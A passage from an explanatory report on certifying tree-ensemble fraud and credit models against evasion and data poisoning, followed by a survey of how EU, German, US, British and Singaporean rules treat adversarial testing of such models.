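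Freezing features should also make a proof faster, since it removes every leaf that conflicts with a frozen value. According to Vidal and Ferry, better algorithms and hardware have made the best solvers between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s. A lender should therefore not rule out trying an exact method on its own model because of the 20-hour failure.

### What a relaxed bound gives up

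The simplest shortcut is to add up the best score that each tree could give within the limit. If the total is negative, the refusal cannot be flipped within that limit. For the applicant who can misstate his income by 1, the total is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which proves that his refusal is safe.

The shortcut fails when the best scores require different inputs. Boosted models often contain trees that push the score in opposite directions, because later trees correct earlier ones. Suppose tree 2 instead gives +1 to incomes below 39 and −1 to the rest. An applicant with an income of 38 and a loan of 12 can misstate his income by up to 5. His total is −1 for stated incomes below 39, −3 from 39 to just under 40, and −1 from 40 upwards, so the lender always refuses him. But the shortcut adds +1 from tree 1, which requires an income of at least 40, +1 from the new tree, which requires an income below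 39, and −1 from tree 3. No income meets both requirements, but the sum is +1, so the shortcut gives no certificate.

Chen and colleagues reduce this error by merging trees. Their method takes a few trees at a time, lists the combinations of leaves that a single input can reach, and treats the group as one larger tree. In the example, merging the two income trees leaves combined scores of 0 and −2. Adding −1 for the loan gives a maximum of −1, which proves that the refusal is safe. Merging more trees brings the bound closer to the exact answer, and the tester can stop at any point and still have a valid bound. The researchers also tried letting the whole-number unknowns in the integer programme take fractional values, but this worked less well. For the particle-physics model, the calculation still took 50 minutes per record, and the bound was only an eighth of the exact value.

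A relaxed method never certifies a decision that an attacker can flip within the limit, but it leaves some safe decisions uncertified. A lender can run the relaxed method first, then use the exact method on the decisions left uncertified. At the particle-physics speeds, checking 4,000 refusals would take about 86 minutes with the relaxed method and 189 days with the exact one. If the relaxed method certified all but 100 of them, the exact method could check the rest in under five days.

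Neural networks need other techniques, such as randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. This method unavoidably loses some accuracy, according to *CEAR* (2026).

### Training with proofs in mind

If no two trees use the same feature and the limit applies to each feature separately, the trees' best scores never conflict and the simple sum is exact. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) studies a less strict version, "large-spread" ensembles, in which trees may share a feature if their thresholds are far enough apart. Picking a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard, so a lender would probably do better to build the restriction into training. It should expect to lose some accuracy, because the restriction rules out many useful trees.

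Exact minimums also test retraining better than rerunning the same attack does, because no attack, whatever its search method, can succeed with a smaller change when change is measured the same way. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, training against worst-case changes raised the average minimum for spam web pages about twentyfold, from 0.00076 to 0.015. For particle physics, it rose from 0.0028 to 0.0084.

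Whether retraining makes a model harder to fool can depend on how changes to the input are measured. Kantchelian and colleagues retrained a boosted model for handwritten digits on more than 11 million adversarial examples, each with only a few pixels altered. An attacker then had to alter many more pixels to fool the model. But when the researchers measured the total size of the changes instead, the retrained model was easier to fool than the original. It was also so hard to analyse that the exact solver had not finished after a day.

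### Limits in money

Most of these proofs limit the change to each feature separately, which treats changing two features as no harder than changing one. For a fraudster, changing both is usually harder. Take an applicant with an income of 38 and a loan of 12 in the original three-tree model. The smallest total change that gets approval adds 2 to the income and takes 2 off the loan. A limit of 2 on each feature allows this, but a limit of 3 on the two changes combined does not.

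The tree-by-tree shortcut misses the difference. With a combined limit of 3, the applicant can get the better score from tree 1 or tree 3 but not both, and the shortcut counts both. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) handles combined limits by tracking how much of the limit each step has used. Its program picks one region within the limit for the first tree, then considers only the parts of that region that are still within the limit for the next.

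The program proves that a refused person can win approval with a feasible change, whereas a security tester wants proof that no such change exists. A lender sets the share of refused applicants who must be able to win approval this way, say 70%, and the program trains a boosted model to match. In simulated deployments, it could guarantee the chosen share for new people in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 2 for an earlier method. It can also check an existing XGBoost model in milliseconds per person, though it misses many of the changes that would work.

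Making refusals easier to reverse conflicts with security, because an applicant who pays off a debt and one who hides it may give the model identical inputs. A lender that does this therefore has to check the changed fields more carefully.

Hossain and colleagues measure the cost of a change by how far it moves someone in the ranking of all applicants, not in money. But their integer programme accepts a separate price for each feature, so a tester could use euros. Suppose a forged payslip costs 400 euros whatever income it shows, and asking for a smaller loan costs the fraudster the difference. The programme would return the cheapest successful fraud, and the lender could compare its cost with the value of the loan. The result would only be as accurate as the tester's price estimates.

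*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) calculates exact minimum costs of this kind, but for phishing websites and with assigned costs. The minimum was about the same for different types of model because the cheapest permitted change determined it for all of them, and greater accuracy did not raise the median. If a 400-euro payslip is enough to get a loan, confirming incomes with employers would probably help the lender more than buying another model.

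### Votes that withstand poisoned records

These certificates apply to a finished model, which a fraud ring may already have influenced through the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a provable defense against such poisoning. The bank splits its training records into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes the majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part using only that record's contents, so an inserted record affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

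Suppose 101 models vote 80 to 21 to block a payment. Each inserted record can at worst move one vote to the other side, which narrows the gap by two. The number of insertions that cannot change the result is:

(80 − 21) / 2 = 29.5, rounded down to 29

After 29 insertions, the vote is at worst 51 to 50 and the bank still blocks the payment. One more insertion could reverse the result. An altered record counts as two changes, because it disappears from one part and may reappear in another, so the guarantee covers only 14 altered records. The guarantee also differs between payments. For example, a vote of 55 to 46 would withstand only four insertions.

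The bank does not need to know which records are poisoned, or whether any are. The guarantee also covers backdoors that depend on poisoned records, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The guarantee does not protect against a supplier who tampers with the training code.

A fraud ring that runs its own shop could insert thousands of payments, but 101 models can withstand at most 50. To withstand 3,000, the bank would need more than 6,000 models. The bank in the Milan poisoning study had roughly 476,000 records, so each model would be trained on about 79 of them. If 1% of the records were frauds, many models would have no frauds in their training data.

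The guarantee is more useful against a careful thief. The less-informed attackers in that study inserted at most about 114 transfers, which a vote of 365 to 136 among 501 models would withstand. But each model would train on only about 950 records. Nine or ten of those would be frauds at a fraud rate of 1%, and about one at a rate of 0.1%, which is very few for learning what fraud looks like.

Levine and Feizi tested their method only on images, but the results indicate that scarce data can weaken the guarantee. With 60,000 handwritten digits, raising the number of parts from 1,200 to 3,000 increased the median guarantee from 448 changes to 509 and lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 93.4%. With 50,000 harder colour photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered accuracy from 70% to 56%, and the guarantee also fell, from nine changes to five. Models trained on too little data disagree more, so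 the majority shrinks. Fraud detection could easily have the same problem.

If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the learning method that needs the least data, so a cleverer proof may not help much.

The bank could instead assign payments to parts by recipient, so that all payments to one shop fall in the same part and affect only one vote. The vote of 80 to 21 would then withstand 29 dishonest shops, however many payments each received. An attacker would have to set up at least 30 shops to change the result, which is much harder than sending 30 payments.

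Features computed from a customer's payment history complicate the guarantee. A single inserted payment can change the customer's averages in the next 20 records, and if those records lie in different parts, that payment can affect up to 21 votes. To keep the guarantee, the bank would have to compute each part's features only from the payments in that part, which would make the features less informative.

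### Use by testers and lenders

The evidence for all these methods comes from research papers. HiddenLayer's account of its fraud-model test describes successful attacks but mentions no certificates. The Luxembourg researchers tried the exact method on public data rather than on the bank's own forest. Vidal and Ferry give aircraft control as an example of a field where developers keep neural networks small enough to verify.

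A lender that uses XGBoost could try verification with little work, because Chen and colleagues have published compatible code. It could also ask a paid tester how many refusals they certified, how many they flipped and how many the solver left undecided. The lender would also need the model's ordinary accuracy to interpret those numbers.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate does not rule out that a change larger than the tested limit could flip the decision. In the first example, the refusal stands if the applicant misstates his income by 1,000 euros, but he can get the loan by misstating it by 2,000. The tester should therefore base the limit on what applicants could plausibly do, not on what the solver can finish in time.

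Limits on individual features suit fraud models poorly because one transfer changes several features together. A limit of 5% on each feature could exclude the record that a real transfer creates and include many records that no transfer could create. The tester can avoid this by limiting the transfers themselves instead. For a single transfer at a given moment, only the amount can vary. There are 1.5 million possible amounts in cents up to 15,000 euros, and a computer can score them all. A series of twelve transfers has far too many combinations to check this way.

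The threat model may also be wrong. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks on credit models leave out borrowers' incentives and lenders' own checks, and a proof can have the same fault. For example, a tester might hold employment type fixed because he believes the bank verifies it, when applicants actually choose it from a menu. The proof would be mathematically correct, but a fraudster could still get the loan by choosing a different job.

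Retraining invalidates the proof, which depends on the model's exact thresholds and scores. If the next version of the three-tree model moves the first threshold from 40 to 39, the applicant with an income of 38 can get approval by raising it to 39. The lender has to repeat the proof for every release, and a relaxed method may be the only one fast enough to finish before the next release.

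## What European law asks of a bank that scores loans

A hypothetical EU bank has built two tree ensembles in-house, one to score consumers who apply for loans and one to stop suspicious card payments. The two EU regulations that matter most for the security of these models are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their use, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to keep their technology secure and working. The AI Act's security duties cover only the credit model, while DORA covers both.

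### Why the fraud model is not high-risk

The AI Act places its main security duties on high-risk systems, and Annex III lists high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", as quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*. The bank's credit model is therefore high-risk. Its payment-fraud model would fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception, because it does not predict whether anyone will repay a loan. The exception matters more for a model that detects forged payslips in loan applications.

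Some compliance websites wrongly classify fraud detection as high-risk. Ailoitte's *Credit, fraud, KYC — all high-risk under Annex III* includes fraud scoring whenever it concerns a person, and Complaix's *EU AI Act compliance for fintech and banks* also puts fraud checks in scope. RiskTemplate (2026) describes fraud detection systems as generally high-risk. Ailoitte and Complaix sell compliance help, so they benefit if banks think more models are covered.

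The exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, according to the law firm William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services*. A bank that used one model both to detect fraud and to assess borrowers could lose the exception. If it used two models but fed the fraud score into the credit model, the credit model would still be high-risk. A tester should then check whether an applicant can win approval by manipulating the fraud score. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on point 5(b), so the final version may settle some borderline cases.

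### What Article 15 covers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes natural changes in a model's inputs from adversarial ones. In loan scoring, a fall in applicants' incomes during a recession is a natural change, and a forged payslip is an adversarial one. A bank needs to test for both, because a model that stays accurate in a recession may still be vulnerable to manipulated inputs.

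Article 15(5), which DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, reproduces in full, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

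The article does not define confidentiality attacks. The term clearly covers attempts to find out whose records were in the training data, and probably covers model extraction too. Lewis Silkin points out that the duty is proportionate, since the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. If the bank limits each applicant to a handful of queries, it could argue that it needs little protection against an attack that takes 200,000.

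The reference to unauthorised third parties fits an outsider who forges a payslip. It fits less well an employee who corrupts training data they can legitimately access, and least well a dishonest supplier. The Act places the duties in Article 15 on the provider, normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. If the bank had bought its credit model from Snoogle, the imaginary supplier of backdoored loan models, Snoogle would have been responsible for assessing the model's security. The bank would have been a deployer, required to follow Snoogle's instructions and monitor the model.

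### Does the bank have to run an attack?

Article 15 names the attacks but does not specify a test. The European Commission's explanatory page, *Article 15*, likewise describes measures to prevent attacks. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats completed test reports as evidence of compliance, but that is the institute's interpretation.

The strongest argument that the bank must test security comes from Article 9, on risk management. It requires the provider to test a high-risk system before use to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements, including those of Article 15. The bank could hardly ensure that its model resists adversarial examples without trying some. However, Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, and the Act does not use the term for credit models. A bank could argue that lawmakers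 left it free to show security in other ways, such as with a robustness certificate.

The Act leaves both the choice of attacks and the pass threshold to the provider. Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. If the bank allowed attacks to turn at most 5% of correct refusals into approvals, the original overdraft model in Luxembourg would have failed, because CoEvA2 succeeded on 8.45% of refused requests. At a limit of 10%, the model would have passed. The standard attacks produced no valid requests, so if the bank had run only those, it would have recorded a success rate of 0% and the model would have passed at any limit. The choice of attack can therefore matter more than the threshold.

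The bank also does not need an outside tester, because Article 43 prescribes assessment by internal control for credit scoring. The provider checks its own system without an independent certification body. It must keep technical documentation, including signed test reports and a description of its cybersecurity measures. A supervisor can ask for these later, so a bank with no record of an attack test would have to explain how else it knows the model is secure.

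### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk credit models apply from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 in a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also gives the December 2027 date.

Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already in use when the high-risk rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Retraining the same kind of forest on newer loans might not count as such a change, but replacing it with a neural network probably would. The bank should not rely on this exemption for long, because most lenders eventually redesign their models.

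Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request, could give the bank a more detailed method. If the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. That October they adopted measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The planned standards include one on cybersecurity for AI. Unless the Commission lists such a standard, the bank has to justify its choice of attacks and thresholds from the general wording of the Act.

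### Testing under DORA

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers information and communication technology (ICT), including the software that runs credit and fraud models alike. Article 24 requires financial firms, except the smallest, to have a testing programme. At least once a year, they must test every ICT system that supports a critical or important function. A function counts as critical or important if, for example, its failure would seriously harm the firm's finances or services. Card payments would almost certainly qualify at this bank, so it must test the system that contains its fraud model every year.

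The bank's own staff can run the tests if they are independent and have no conflict of interest. Article 25 lists suitable tests, including vulnerability scans, source code reviews, end-to-end tests and penetration tests. It does not mention evasion or poisoning. Conventional security tests might therefore satisfy the wording of Article 25 but leave out the attacks in the Milan studies.

A yearly test also misses most versions of a frequently retrained model. DORA's detailed rules partly address this by requiring firms to test system changes before deploying them.

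Supervisors also select some larger or more important firms for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers' methods on the firm's live systems. These firms normally undergo a test at least every three years. The EU's technical rules require the attack phase to last at least 12 weeks. An outside provider must supply the threat intelligence, which describes who might attack the firm and how.

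Article 27 requires these testers to have a good reputation and proven expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-team testing. They must also be accredited in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct, and external testers must have professional indemnity insurance. The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must use external testers. Other selected firms may use their own staff if the supervisor approves, but must hire external testers for every third test. None of these conditions requires experience with machine-learning models.

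A threat-led test can include the fraud model, but it isn't guaranteed to. If the agreed goal is to disrupt card payments, testers can reach it by stealing an administrator's password, without fooling the model. If the goal is to move 500,000 euros out of customers' accounts, they have a reason to attack the model, because it could block the transfers. A bank that wants evidence about its model should therefore propose a goal that gives testers a reason to attack it. The supervisor can also ask for such a goal, because it has to approve the scope of the test.

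After the test, the firm gives the supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. The supervisor then attests that the firm followed the rules for the test, so that other EU supervisors can accept it. The attestation does not cover how well the firm's defences performed, so a bank could receive one even if the testers had stolen the full 500,000 euros.

### What BaFin adds

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, is much more specific about attacks on models. *BaFin's Orientierungshilfe KI* (December 2025) applies DORA's requirements to AI systems. BaFin says it may be useful, depending on how critical the system is, to simulate poisoning and evasion attacks, run penetration tests that target weaknesses specific to AI, and test performance on greatly altered data. If the bank bought the system, it can involve the manufacturer in the tests and ask for evidence that they were done.

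BaFin, citing Article 9 of DORA, writes that firms must protect AI systems in operation against adversarial attacks, model poisoning and inference attacks. It is less firm about testing, and treats simulating such attacks as only one of several measures that can make sense. The German bank would therefore struggle to defend having no protection, but it can choose how to check the protection it has.

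The guidance also covers retraining, where the Milan attacker inserted his transfers. BaFin recommends using trusted sources for training data, recording each version of the model and running security analyses to find hidden manipulation in the model or its data. It treats training datasets as assets that a firm must identify and document under DORA. These steps would help an investigator trace a poisoned record and rebuild an earlier version of the model, but they would not stop a thief whose undisputed transfers come from the bank's own trusted payment system.

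BaFin's guidance is non-binding, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026). PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* notes that it deliberately covers only ICT risks and leaves out model logic. Evasion is hard to place within that boundary, because an attacker who gets a payment past the model exploits its logic even when the software works as designed. But BaFin lists evasion attacks by name, so a German bank would struggle to argue that they lie outside the guidance. QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* describes the guidance as a shift towards treating models themselves as targets of attack. That seems right, although "tighten" in the title is too strong for guidance that creates no new duty.

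### Rules in the United States

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American banking regulators issued SR 26-2 to replace SR 11-7, their best-known guidance on model risk, which had been in force since 2011. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional fraud and credit models, including those that use machine learning, but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

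SR 26-2 describes tests on data from outside the training sample or from a later period, comparisons of predictions with real outcomes, and critical review by independent experts. It does not mention evasion, poisoning or any other adversarial test. An American bank could include an attack test in the expert review, but it could also follow all of the guidance without one. The guidance creates no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

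The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also announced that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. Such a request imposes no rules, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

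The US Treasury released a separate Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. It adapts NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to finance, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. A firm first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, and its answers determine how many control objectives apply, from 21 at the first stage to all 230 at the fourth, according to Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. A reference guide gives examples of effective evidence for each control (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

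The Treasury's framework is voluntary, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that it will become a reference point in examinations and contracts. The NIST framework it builds on suggests red-team exercises and measures such as the time an attacker needs to get past a defence, according to a copy on the compliance site myctrl.tools. A bank that adopts the Treasury's framework could use the same measures for its fraud model.

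NIST is also working on how to test AI systems. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft four-stage method, which was open for public comment until 6 October 2026. Organisations can adapt the method to their own goals, so two banks could follow it and run quite different tests. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) is more relevant to a bank with a fraud model. It matches the attacks in NIST's classification of adversarial machine learning with security controls that many American organisations already use. However, it is an outline for guidance on controls, and a bank would still need to test the controls it adopts.

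### Britain and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, set out five principles for model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23. They cover how a bank identifies, governs, develops and validates its models, and how it limits their risks. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. It sets expectations rather than rules. None of the five principles is specifically about adversarial attacks, but a supervisor could still ask a bank why its independent validators ignored such attacks.

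The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has relied on its existing rules instead of writing separate ones for AI. Those binding rules require firms to have sound systems and controls and to work for good outcomes for retail customers. They apply to a bank whose fraud model fails, but they do not specify which attacks its testers should try or how many may succeed.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on managing AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover the whole life of an AI system, including evaluation and testing. Controls would be stricter where the risk is greater. MAS can consider a breach of its guidelines when it assesses a firm's risk, though a breach is not in itself an offence. The guidelines are separate from Singapore's assurance pilot, in which companies volunteered to have their applications tested.

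| Text | Binding? | Adversarial tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, credit models | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Names attacks but no specific test | Provider sets its own |
| DORA | Yes | Names penetration tests, not attacks on models | None |
| BaFin guidance | No | Names simulated poisoning and evasion | None |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | No | None named | None |
| US Treasury framework | No | Builds on a NIST framework that suggests red-team exercises | None that a bank must meet |
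| NIST draft on testing | No | Chosen by each organisation | Chosen by each organisation |
| PRA statement SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | No principle specific to them | None |
| FCA rules | Yes | No separate test for AI | None |
| MAS proposal | No | General duty to evaluate and test | Depends on the risk |

### Flexible rules or a required standard

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies defend flexibility because a practice that suits one bank may not suit another. This argument is somewhat persuasive for attack tests, since an attack designed for one bank's model may not apply to another's. Small lenders also have reason to prefer flexible rules, because a compulsory test could cost more than the fraud it prevents.

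Some commentators also think strict rules could deter banks from using useful models. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that SR 11-7 was designed to counter the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. This is a fair concern for fraud detection. A bank that kept weak fixed rules because a better model was hard to certify might lose more money to ordinary criminals than it saved by preventing losses to sophisticated criminals.

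Flexible rules, however, let a bank choose a test it is likely to pass, such as by reporting results for C-PGD but not for the much stronger MoEvA2. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains more broadly that the new American guidance leaves bankers to sort out many of the risks of AI, especially AI agents, for themselves. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators' "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests.

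A common pass mark for fraud or credit models would be premature while banks' results are so hard to compare. A required reporting method, like the one for face checks, is easier to justify. Supervisors could require every large lender to report its threat model, the attacks it tried and the error rates for attackers and honest customers. The reports could be confidential, so that criminals would not learn which features to manipulate. Banks might still pick weak attacks, but a supervisor with twenty reports could see which bank had tested less thoroughly than the others.

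### Has any supervisor acted?

No supervisor appears to have publicly penalised a bank for failing to run an adversarial test on a fraud or credit model. This is only weak evidence that supervisors are satisfied, because they usually raise such problems with banks in private and could fine a bank for poor controls without mentioning the missing test.

Supervisors have little legal basis for penalising a bank solely because it has not tested its credit model against attacks. The AI Act's duties for credit models do not yet apply. Once they do, a provider that breaches them could be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. DORA already allows supervisors to act against a bank that does not test its critical systems, but if the bank had run a conventional penetration test, they would have to argue that it was not enough.

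BaFin has taken the closest public step so far. In May 2026 it announced that a new division would carry out targeted inspections of financial firms, according to Reuters' *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* (2026). BaFin was responding to the growing cyber risk from advances in AI, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, rather than to untested fraud and credit models. An inspector could still ask whether anyone has tried to fool the bank's models, and BaFin's own guidance would give them good reason to.
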